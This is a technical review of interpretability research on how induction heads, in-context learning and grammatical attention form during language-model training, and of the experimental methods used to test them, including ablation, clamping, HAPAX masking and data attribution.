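Each token's profile has 16 numbers, one for each attention head. To calculate each number, the team considered small random changes to that head's weights and checked whether the changes that hurt the model overall also hurt the prediction of that token by more than average. If they did, the head supports the prediction, and if they made the token more likely, the head suppresses it. The team then plotted the tokens in two dimensions at four checkpoints using UMAP, a standard technique for this.

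The result was a long, thin cloud running from tokens that most heads support to tokens that most heads suppress. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the induction circuit was forming, the cloud thickened as tokens that complete a repeated pattern separated from the rest. Other methods had already found that circuit, so this was a useful check. The team also found an unexpected feature in the plot, which they call the "spacing fin". It is mostly spaces that follow other spaces, arranged roughly by how many came before. They infer that the model has some way of counting spaces, but they don't yet know how it works.

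The biological term is useful mainly for the method it suggests. As with genes, researchers can look for parts that respond together and treat them as candidates for a shared function, without specifying the function in advance. The comparison is otherwise limited, because cells are parts of an embryo, whereas tokens are text that the network reads. UMAP also distorts large distances, so the overall shape of the cloud means little, and the fin is probably due partly to a tokenizer that often treats spaces as separate tokens.

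### Shared causes and coarse checkpoints

Two things can begin together because both depend on a third. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve benchmarks. On four of these (exam questions and mathematical word problems, each in English and Chinese), no model did better than guessing until its overall loss fell to about 2.2.

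A model's abilities to answer English exam questions and to solve Chinese word problems presumably both depend on something more general that improves as the loss falls. Their curves look like those of a cause and its effect, but it would be odd to conclude that the first ability produces the second.

Widely spaced checkpoints make such coincidences more common. Suppose that only the checkpoints at steps 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 of the invented series survive. Both scores now break at step 4,000, so we can no longer see that the induction heads came first. Du and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, which was often enough to study slow progress on benchmarks. That interval is about 17 times as long as the whole window in which induction heads formed in the 2022 models. Saving a large model every 20 steps, as Kangaslahti and colleagues did with their small ones,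 may be impractical.

### Jumps made by the metric

A sudden change may also come from how researchers score the model. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) examined reports that large models suddenly acquire abilities that smaller ones lack. If a task counts as solved only when all $L$ tokens of the answer are right, and the model gets each token right independently with probability $p$, its accuracy is $p^L$. For a ten-token answer, as $p$ rises evenly through 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, accuracy goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. The ability seems to appear suddenly even though the model gets steadily better at predicting each token.

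In GPT-3 models doing arithmetic, the team found that accuracy jumped with model size, while the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. When tested on more questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact answer, and the other gives credit only if the right option is the model's first choice.

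Their argument is about model size, but the same arithmetic applies to successive checkpoints. The effect they describe can distort few-shot accuracy, especially when answers are several tokens long, but not the token-loss difference, which averages log probabilities instead of scoring answers as right or wrong. The 2022 phase change also appeared in the loss itself, so an all-or-nothing metric can't explain it.

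Measures of structure can also jump when the underlying change is gradual. Attention weights depend on exponentials of matching scores. Suppose a head can attend to 500 positions, one of which matches, and the scores of the other 499 stay at zero. If the match's score rises evenly through 2, 4, 6 and 8, its share of the attention goes from 1% to 10%, 45% and 86%. That jump is real in the sense that the network uses those attention weights, even though the score rose steadily. In the model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the link between the circuit's two layers had been strengthening since about step 2,000, long before the heads' prefix-matching scores rose.

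Some jumps still appear when the metric changes. Du and colleagues rescored two of their benchmarks by the probability a model assigned to the right answer, and improvement still began at a loss of about 2.2. A second continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve before that point, though they argue that this need not mean better answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the warning about metrics, uses continuous measures from inside the network and still reports discontinuities.

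Theory also gives a reason to expect abrupt changes in this case. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reduces a two-layer circuit to two quantities, the strength of attention to the previous token and the strength of matching. The loss barely changes while both are near zero, drops sharply when both are around 1 and then levels off again. A steady increase in both would therefore produce a sudden fall in loss, however finely it was measured.

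### Abilities that appear and then fade

Researchers who stop watching once an ability has appeared may miss its disappearance. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on sequences of handwritten characters and labels. Each sequence had eight labelled characters and then an unlabelled one. The right label for the last character was always in the sequence, and each type of character kept its label throughout training, so a model could either look the label up or memorise it. To see which a model was doing, the team replaced the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random for each sequence, which made memorised labels useless.

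Accuracy on this test rose and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so it did not show the decline. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Deeper models showed the same decline, but a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in a two-layer model and examined its internal workings. The strategy that eventually took over was a hybrid. The model had memorized which label belonged to each type of character, but it relied on finding that label in the prompt and copying it.

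The induction heads in the second layer barely changed during this switch. The change was in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. When the team put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, the models behaved much as they had with their original weights, including during the period of in-context learning. When the team froze the first layer partway through training, behaviour stopped changing.

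The second-layer heads formed as in-context learning appeared and remained after it disappeared. They were part of the mechanism, but tracking them alone would not have shown whether the mechanism was still in use.

The two strategies also helped each other. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the model got stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly once the team supplied second-layer weights from a model that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. The team calls this relationship "coopetition" because the hybrid strategy competed with in-context learning in the first layer but helped build the parts that in-context learning needed in the second.

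Large language models won't necessarily lose in-context learning. It persisted, including in a 12-layer model, when the prompt contained the exact image the model had to label, rather than just another example of the same character. Ordinary text repeats exact words all the time, which may help language models keep the ability.

### The argument for a science of training

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a science of AI has to study training, because a finished model is one snapshot of that process. They object to correcting unwanted behaviour after training without asking why it developed. An explanation of the training process could apply to every model it produces, while an explanation of one finished model may hold only for that set of weights.

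One of their examples concerns neurons that respond to a single class of image. These neurons once seemed a promising way to interpret a network, but researchers later found that such selectivity hurt performance and traced it to an early phase of training. The finished network did not need these neurons, and researchers could explain why it had them only by looking at its training history.

Biderman and colleagues would measure progress by three abilities: predicting how training will turn out, correcting it while it is under way, and designing it to produce chosen properties. Developers can already predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of computation, but they predict capabilities and biases much less well. Watching checkpoints helps most directly with prediction. For the other two, researchers have to change the training and see whether the result changes as expected. Biderman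 and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues on grammar as an example.

Biderman and colleagues answer four objections to developing a theory of neural networks. One is that engineering already succeeds without theory. They reply that engineering lessons often fail to carry over from one scale to the next, and that engineering gives little warning of failures. Others are that neural networks are too complicated or too random for theory. They respond that thermodynamics and genetics treat random processes statistically, and that partial regularities in training already support useful predictions.

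The third objection is that AI systems could take over the research, even if people can't follow their reasoning. Biderman and colleagues answer that this might produce better models faster without explaining why those models fail. Their answer is convincing against automated searches for better models, but less so against automated research that aims at theories people can test.

Some safety researchers say they can't wait for a theory before trying to prevent harm. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary and propose to supplement them. They blame many recurring failures, such as jailbreaks, on patching finished models. That is plausible, but they name only two recent examples of more robust methods, so the practical benefit is still mostly a prediction.

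## Changing training to test what a structure is needed for

Checkpoints can show that a structure and an ability appear together, but not whether the network needs the structure to learn the ability. Researchers test this with training-time interventions, which hold the structure back or make it form sooner, and observe the effect on the ability. The 2022 experiment with smeared keys is one example.

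Ablation answers a different question, whether the finished network needs the structure to exercise an ability it already has. The two answers can disagree.

| | Removing the structure after training harms the ability | Removing it after training does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Preventing it during training harms the ability** | The network needs it both to learn and to perform | The network needs it only to learn |
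| **Preventing it during training does no harm** | This network relies on it, but training can find another way | The network needs it for neither |

Even a clear ablation result can be misleading. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, point out that a structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and still be hard to remove. For example, a structure might form early in training and stop being useful, and later layers might learn to cancel its output. If researchers then delete the structure, the cancelling signal remains and may make the network fail, even though the network was not using the structure.

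If an ability fails to develop when training is changed to keep a structure from forming, the cause may be a side effect of the change rather than the missing structure. An ability that develops anyway is firmer evidence that it does not need the structure, provided that the structure really did not form.

### Changing the loss: grammar in BERT

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind when few researchers tested interpretations this way. They used BERT, a language model from 2018 that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Earlier studies had found that some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to its adjective and another to its verb. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they picked the best head for each relation and counted how often its strongest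 link was to the right word.

They tested grammar with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". The model is right if it scores the grammatical sentence higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

In all three training runs, the attention structure appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss, at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply soon afterwards. This order suggests that the models' grammatical ability depends on the structure. But across 25 BERT models trained from different random seeds (the numbers that set the initial weights and the order of the data), those with more of the structure were no better at grammar.

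To get past this, the team added a term to the loss:

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is BERT's ordinary loss on hidden words, and $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that an automatic parser marks as grammatically dependent on $x_i$. $\gamma$ is the strongest attention in any head from the first word of the pair to the second, plus the strongest in any head in the other direction. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatical neighbours, and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps the models compared as follows.

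| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

With the penalty on throughout training, the model showed no clear jump in either attention structure or grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, but the scores support a weaker claim, since the penalised model still picked the right sentence two times out of three and kept about 70% of the ordinary model's margin over guessing. They also acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. Rewarding the structure did not improve BLiMP accuracy and made the loss much worse.

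The penalty may also have affected more than grammar. Grammatically related words are often close together, and attention in the penalised model depended less on distance, so the model may have made poorer use of nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues accept that some closely related factor could be responsible, but reply that when they made the structure appear at different times, the model's grammar still improved only afterwards.

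Surprisingly, penalising the structure for only the first 3,000 steps made it appear sooner and more strongly afterwards, and the loss ended slightly lower. However, the BLiMP gain is within the margin of error, and the other advantages were no longer statistically significant with longer training. The team attributes the effect to competition between the structure and another strategy, which seems to draw on words from further away and which a model still under the penalty learned at around step 6,000. Lifting the penalty while the model was learning that strategy produced the worst models. When the team lifted it much later, the structure never showed its usual sudden increase, which resembles the critical periods of animal development.

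### Holding activations fixed: the parts of an induction circuit

A penalty works indirectly, by raising the loss for some solutions more than others. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) controlled activations directly. Their method, which they call clamping, fixes some of a network's activations at chosen values throughout training while the rest of the network learns. They based it on optogenetics, a technique neuroscientists use to switch chosen neurons on or off with light in a living animal.

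The model was a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads in the second layer. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with labels, then another example of one of the two characters, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed at random from prompt to prompt. At first the model learned only to guess between the two labels in the prompt. After a long plateau, its accuracy rose abruptly from 50% to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer.

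Several heads became induction heads, and the team tested whether the network needed them all. Removing the strongest from the trained network lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other made almost no difference. When the team switched off every second-layer head except the strongest, the network reached about 98% accuracy. The heads' contributions add together, and the weaker heads can jointly replace the strongest, so a small drop after removing one head doesn't show that the head contributes little.

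The team then trained the network from scratch with only one second-layer head active, and repeated this for each head. Every one of these networks learned the task, but later than the full network did. So the extra heads aren't needed to perform the task or to learn it, but they make learning faster. "Needed to learn" can therefore mean needed to learn at all or needed to learn as quickly, and if an experiment stopped early, a slower network would look like one that can't learn.

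Clamping also helped to explain the sudden jump. Suppose a network must learn three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ whose product should be 1, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Training changes $a$ at a rate proportional to $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. If a researcher clamps $b$ and $c$ at 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as high. With nothing clamped, each number changes slowly until the others have grown, so the loss stays flat and then drops. With two clamped, the third approaches 1 along a smooth exponential curve. A smooth curve therefore suggests that researchers have isolated a part with no hidden parts whose learning depends on one another.

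Singh and colleagues applied this test to a circuit with a single induction head, and clamped different steps to their ideal behaviour:

- Giving the network perfect attention to the previous token hardly changed the shape of the loss curve.
- Supplying the whole first-layer computation, including the copied information, shortened the abrupt change from about 200,000 training iterations to 75,000.
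- With all of the matching supplied, the network learned to copy the label along a smooth curve.
- With the first layer and the copying supplied, it learned to match along a nearly smooth curve.

They concluded that the jump comes from three interacting subcircuits: one carries out the previous-token step in the first layer, one does the matching in the induction head, and one copies the label to the output. Most earlier work had treated the copying as easy. The subcircuits correspond to the three quantities that Muşat and colleagues later derived mathematically for a similar task.

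The division also predicts how the data affect timing. Adding more types of character slowed only the matching, while adding more possible labels slowed only the copying. Both changes delay the jump in the full network, so the jump alone doesn't show which part was slow. These results come from one small network on an artificial task, and clamping shows how fast a part develops when the other parts are already perfect, which they never are in ordinary training.

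### Leaving targets out of the loss: HAPAX

The HAPAX experiment, first released by Şahin and colleagues in November 2025, bears most directly on the 2022 hypothesis. Its name comes from *hapax legomenon*, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The method leaves the text unchanged but removes the reward for copying.

HAPAX drops a token from the loss if it has followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. These are the tokens that an induction head could predict. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", the second "cat" and the second "sat" don't count, because "The cat" and "cat sat" have both occurred before. If the second sentence began "The cat slept" instead, "slept" would count.

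HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also trains the model against it. The loss counts only where the current token and the next one form a new pair, so copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token always gives a wrong prediction.

The team trained two models with a billion weights each on 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which masked 31.7% of the tokens. They then measured three things.

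On repeated sequences of random tokens, which test copying, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower in relative terms than the ordinary model's. Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, and its score rose gradually. Six of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores lowered the probability of the token they should have copied.

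Abstractive tasks, such as giving a country's capital or translating a word, require the model to produce an answer rather than pick it out of the prompt. Across 34 of these tasks, with five worked examples in each prompt, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears as the answer to one of the examples. When the team excluded such examples, HAPAX averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. On this second test, both models began to improve at about the same point in training.

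The token-loss difference jumped early in training in the ordinary model, as in 2022, but got worse in the HAPAX model. The team then recomputed it using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. The ordinary model's jump disappeared, and the HAPAX model did at least as well as the ordinary one.

Masking a third of the tokens also leaves the model less to learn from, so the team trained a control model with the same number of tokens masked at random. After 5,000 steps, its accuracy on random repetition was 93.5%, against 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. The drop in copying therefore came from the choice of masked tokens rather than their number. The team stopped training the control at 5,000 steps, before the end of a full run, so it can't show how random masking would have affected the final scores on abstractive tasks.

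HAPAX's apparent advantage on the second test may partly reflect a learned tendency to avoid repetition. In the sentiment task, the answer is either positive or negative. If the examples exclude the right answer, they all show the wrong one, and a model that avoids repetition is likely to do well simply by not repeating what it has seen. HAPAX scored 36.8% there and the ordinary model 2.7%. With ordinary prompts, the bias favoured the ordinary model, which scored 64.6% against 17.4% for HAPAX. The fairest comparison is on tasks where the answer hardly ever appears among the examples, so excluding it makes practically no difference. On eight translation tasks, HAPAX averaged 6.1% and the ordinary model 4.3%. On four tasks about word forms and meanings, such as plurals and past tenses, the scores were 39.8% and 30.3%. The accuracies are low, and part of HAPAX's lead may come from copying fewer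 wrong answers, but there is no sign that it failed to acquire the ability.

The main comparison used one random seed. Two more pairs of runs, on different hardware and with a different number format, showed similar patterns, as did a pair of models with 2.8 billion weights. In that last pair, HAPAX scored 25.2% with ordinary prompts and the other model scored 23.0%.

HAPAX shows that models can learn abstractive tasks from examples without the abrupt, widespread formation of induction heads. Weak induction may still play a role, because the model could still copy to some extent. A stricter version also masked near-repetitions, such as the same word with and without a leading space, and cut copying accuracy by 89%. The model's average score on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, although its translation score rose to 7.9%. The lower average may reflect lost training, because the stricter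 version masked more than half of all tokens.

### Adding copying to the data: Bi-Induct

If induction heads drove in-context learning in general, extra training on copying might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with a method they call Bi-Induct. They inserted snippets of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again into ordinary training text. Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order, or mixed forward and reversed repeats. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the natural passages, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and one billion weights, using the same amount of computation for every model of a given size.

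At the two smaller model sizes, Bi-Induct produced slightly more strong induction heads, and in earlier layers, than training only on natural text. At a billion weights, the model trained only on natural text instead had the earlier and higher peaks in induction-head activity. The paper's claim that Bi-Induct "reliably increases induction-head activity" is therefore too strong.

Few-shot performance did not track differences in the heads. On 14 standard benchmarks, the natural-only model and the best Bi-Induct version differed by at most 0.3 percentage points at every size. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or picking an item from a list, the smaller models did about equally well with or without snippets, and the largest did clearly better without them. Bi-Induct models were also worse at predicting ordinary text at every size.

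Sabry and Belz call a structure visible if it shows up in a measurement such as an induction score, and load-bearing if it supports a behaviour that gets worse without it. To test whether induction heads were load-bearing, they removed the strongest ones from the trained models (one per layer at these sizes) and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of heads at random. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the 19 simple tasks.

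| Weights | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With copied snippets: induction heads removed | With copied snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 500 million | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every model size, the heads that formed on natural text mattered more than those that formed with extra practice. The smallest model's figures are noisy, since removing random heads improved it by 17%, but the larger models show the same ranking.

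If ablating an induction head harms a network less, the network may rely less on induction, or it may have spare heads that take over. In the network that Singh and colleagues studied, removing the strongest head did little harm, even though that head could do nearly the whole task, because other heads took over. Sabry and Belz favour this explanation for the Bi-Induct models and suggest that the early snippets led several heads to learn induction and later serve as backups. If so, these models could still need induction even though they don't need any single head. Removing all the induction heads together would help distinguish the two explanations. The snippets also replaced natural text, which may account for some of the poorer results.

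### Tracing heads back to their training data

Sabry and Belz guessed which data would build induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead start from a head and work back to the training text that shaped it. They use influence functions, a statistical method for estimating how a model would change if one training example had counted for more. The influence of an example $z$ on a head is

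$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$$

Here $\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the example, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. $H^{-1}$ adjusts that movement for the curvature of the loss. $f$ measures how strongly the head raises the score of the token it should copy, and $\nabla f$ gives the direction of weight change that would increase $f$. A large positive result means learning from the example pushes the head towards induction. The calculation covers only the head's own weights, so it misses any effect the example has through earlier layers.

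The examples with the most influence were highly repetitive: XML, LaTeX, program code, database entries and strings of gibberish. The top 10% accounted for up to half of the total influence.

The researchers checked these estimates by retraining Pythia models of 14 to 160 million weights over the period in which induction heads form. When they prevented the most influential examples, up to 10% of the total, from affecting the weights, the heads formed later. When they duplicated such examples, the heads formed sooner. Doing the same with random examples had no comparable effect.

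In every case the heads eventually reached similar strength. Induction scores still rose when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the window at random. These examples therefore affect how quickly the heads form, but no small set of them is essential, presumably because some repetition occurs almost everywhere in text. Şahin and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wang and Murfet on a model with 3 million parameters, in which giving chosen tokens more or less weight in training could not only speed up or delay the formation of induction heads but also prevent it.

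### Whether these findings contradict HAPAX

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* also reports that in-context learning got worse when the researchers slowed the formation of induction heads and improved when they sped it up. They present this as direct causal evidence for the 2022 hypothesis. HAPAX seems to show the opposite, that models with few induction heads can learn from examples in context about as well as others.

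The two studies' results are compatible because they measured different things. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* compares the loss at the 500th token with the average over the first 50, which is closely related to token-loss difference. HAPAX also made token-loss difference worse, so the studies agree on that measure. They could disagree about few-shot accuracy on abstractive tasks, but only one of them tested it.

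| | *Mechanistic Data Attribution* | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model retrained | 160 million weights | 2.8 billion weights |
| Change to training | Up to 10% of examples removed or duplicated for a limited period | About a third of tokens left out of the loss throughout |
| Induction heads | Form later or sooner, then reach similar strength | Fewer and weaker to the end |
| Token-loss measure | Rises and falls with the heads | Gets worse |
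| Few-shot accuracy on abstractive tasks | No result | Roughly unchanged |

The papers' conclusions conflict. Both experiments support the view that copying contributes much of in-context learning if the term means predicting ordinary text better as more of it is available. But if the term includes working out a new answer from a few examples, HAPAX is evidence against the general claim, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* provides no evidence to the contrary.

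The HAPAX results still suggest that induction contributes to some few-shot learning. The HAPAX model did worse than the ordinary model on nearly all tasks whose answer appears in the prompt. For example, it chose the first of three listed words correctly 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. A learned tendency to avoid repeating anything could explain some of that gap.

Even for the token-loss measure, the causal evidence is indirect. The researchers changed the data, and both the induction heads and the in-context learning score changed. Repetitive text might also teach other parts of the network to copy, and those parts could improve the score. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that such confounders remain possible. Induction heads probably contribute to the change in the score, since they are known to copy, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

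### Substitutes, and the cost of larger models

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried and failed to block induction heads more directly. They first added the heads' average prefix-matching score to the loss as a penalty. When they calculated the score on random sequences, the model learned to avoid the attention pattern on those sequences but kept using it in ordinary text. When they calculated it on the training text, the scores fell everywhere, but the model could still copy because its heads had learned to attend one position away from the usual place and read the same information there.

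Next, they reset the weights of any head whose score rose above 0.3. In a model with 160 million weights, this led to three times as many induction heads as normal training. The network kept developing ways to copy as long as copying helped it predict the text.

A low induction score therefore doesn't prove that a network has lost the ability to copy. If the HAPAX team had stopped at the first penalty and checked only the attention patterns, they might have concluded that abstractive learning survives without copying, when the network was still copying. Researchers need to test both the structure and the behaviour it supposedly produces, as the HAPAX team did with random repetition. The penalised BERT may likewise have learned part of its grammar through attention patterns that the penalty didn't cover.

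The compute required limits the use of these methods on large models. Each condition needs its own training run, and ideally several, to separate the effect of the intervention from chance. One HAPAX run took about 576 GPU-hours for a model with one billion weights and 1,344 for one with 2.8 billion, and the larger models were trained slightly less than their size called for. Chen, Luo and Pan traced influential examples in models with one and seven billion weights, but did not check the results by retraining those models because it would have taken too much compute. Researchers outside the companies that train much larger models can mostly experiment only on the finished networks.

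## Switching off parts of a trained network

Ablation needs no new training run and costs little more than running the finished network again.

### The procedure

The researcher first picks a component and a behaviour with a numerical score, such as accuracy on a task or loss on certain tokens, then chooses a value to replace the component's output. The researcher runs the network again on the same inputs, usually letting every later layer recompute from the altered residual stream, and compares the new score with the old one.

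The last step is to repeat this with randomly chosen components of the same kind. Damage to almost any part of a network can lower a score a little, so a drop is informative only if it is larger than random damage would cause. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a large difference in models that had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the right name. The models had received extra training to make this behaviour depend on a small circuit. Cutting all of the circuit's connections reduced median accuracy to 52%, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 98%.

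### What to write in the component's place

Later layers of a transformer always receive some vector, so switching off a component means replacing its output with another value. Suppose a head's output along one direction is 6 on half the prompts and 4 on the rest. Setting it to 0 removes the difference between prompts, but also removes a constant 5 that later layers may depend on. Setting it to the average, 5, removes only the difference. Using the head's output from another prompt gives 4 or 6, both normal values, but either could supply false information about the current prompt.

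| Replacement | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero amounts to no contribution | It also removes the constant part of the output |
| Average over a set of inputs | The set is suitable, and only departures from the average matter | The average may be a value that never occurs |
| Output from another input (resampling) | The other input differs in the relevant respect | It adds information about the wrong input, and results vary with the choice |
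| The constant that does the least damage | The best constant is a fair stand-in for the component's absence | The best constant may also lie outside the normal range |

Zero is the simplest replacement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason it should be neutral for the model, so it repeats its main experiments with averages. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) zeroes attention heads and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head "under complete removal". The last row of the table comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), which searches for the constant that gives the lowest loss. If another replacement does more damage, the excess comes from misleading later layers, which the paper calls spoofing, rather than from losing the component's information.

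All four replacements can produce a combination of activations that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that the network was not trained on such states and may respond erratically. One of their examples is an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. That layer runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so no later component could react to the head's removal. Yet zeroing the head sometimes raised the correct token's score, even when the head had been raising it too. This happened because the network normalises the residual stream before computing its output, dividing it by a measure of its overall size. Removing the head made the stream smaller, so the division amplified everything that remained.

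The choice of replacement values can also determine whether an effect appears. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits extracted from one range of inputs seemed to work slightly better on that range than on others. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampled values, but in none with averages. With zeros it vanished, and in two models it reversed. The paper attributes the apparent specialisation to the resampled values.

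### Removing a part and keeping only that part

Removing a component tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers keep the component and replace everything else. A component can pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose two units each output 1 when they detect a repeated phrase, and the next layer passes on the larger of the two values. Removing either unit leaves the result at 1, because the other is sufficient, but removing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered. This kind of redundancy is common in trained networks, including among the induction heads that Singh and colleagues studied. In *Circuit Condensation*, cutting the whole circuit for the name task severely damaged performance, but only 15% of its connections mattered when cut individually.

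If the next layer passed on the smaller value instead, each unit would be necessary and neither sufficient.

The result of a sufficiency test depends heavily on the replacement values, because the test overwrites nearly the whole network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a circuit and found that 33% of the model's predictions survived when zeros replaced everything else, but only 3% when resampled values did. Zeros did better for a reason unrelated to the circuit. Most of what the model writes at a position lowers the score of the token it finally predicts. Zeroing the rest of the network removes this effect, so the predicted token can score higher than in the intact model. In the matching necessity test, on the same components, the choice of replacement changed the result by only seven points.

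### One induction head against 24 random heads

A recent test of induction heads shows how much the comparison with random heads matters. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) found the head with the highest induction score in each of eight small language models and set its output to zero. He tested the models on completing copied synthetic sequences, a task induction heads should help with. He then did the same with 24 random heads per model, and also removed the MLP block in the induction head's layer.

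In the table, positive numbers mean the model got worse at copying. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the induction head's effect exceeded the average for random heads.

| Model | Induction head removed | z-score against random heads | MLP block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | −0.1 | 0.26 |
| GPT-2 | −0.06 | −1.5 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
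| OPT-125m | 0.47 | 9.6 | 0.14 |
| OPT-350m | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-70m | 1.41 | 0.9 | 2.16 |
| Pythia-160m | 1.65 | 4.2 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.09 | 2.1 | −0.27 |

The effect is clear in OPT-125m and Pythia-160m, and probably present in Pythia-410m. In all three the p-value was 0.04, the lowest that a comparison with 24 random heads can give. The GPT-2 models showed no sign of an effect.

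The comparison with random heads makes Pythia-70m a weaker case than its drop in score alone would suggest. Its score fell by 1.41, three times as much as in OPT-125m, but the model has only 48 heads, and the effects of removing random ones varied so widely that 1.41 was less than one standard deviation above their average. Pythia-410m had a small drop that stands out because removing random heads had so little effect.

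Saldaña Ulloa also checked whether the damage in Pythia-160m was general. The intact model predicts real words better than impossible letter strings, and removing the induction head hardly changed this gap, which went from 4.32 to 4.36 bits per byte. Removing a random head hardly changed it either.

Even the clear effects were partial. Pythia-160m's score fell by about 9%, so the rest of the network still did most of the copying. In five of the eight models, removing the MLP block did more harm than removing the head. This comparison is biased towards a larger effect for the MLP, because a block contains thousands of neurons, and the MLP results had no random control. Saldaña Ulloa therefore concludes that induction circuits contribute causally to in-context learning, not that attention matters more than the MLPs. Because the task was copying, the experiment does not test whether these heads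 help a model learn a new task from examples.

### How researchers found self-repair

The weak results in GPT-2 could come from redundancy among heads that are all active at once. They could also come from self-repair, in which later components change their contributions after an ablation and preserve part of the behaviour.

Kevin Wang and colleagues noticed this in 2022 while studying how GPT-2 small does the name task. A few heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers removed these heads, others that had contributed little began to copy the name. They suspected that dropout was the cause, since this training technique switches off random parts of a network and might lead it to develop backups.

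In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled out dropout as a general explanation for self-repair by finding self-repair in a model trained without it, a 7-billion-weight member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its output raises the score of the model's answer when the rest of the network is held fixed. Its total effect is how much that score changes when researchers remove the layer and let later layers respond. Removing a layer should do at least as much harm as its direct effect implies, because later layers also lose an input, but for most layers and prompts it did less.

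Two responses accounted for the difference. In one example, when the team removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the responses were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

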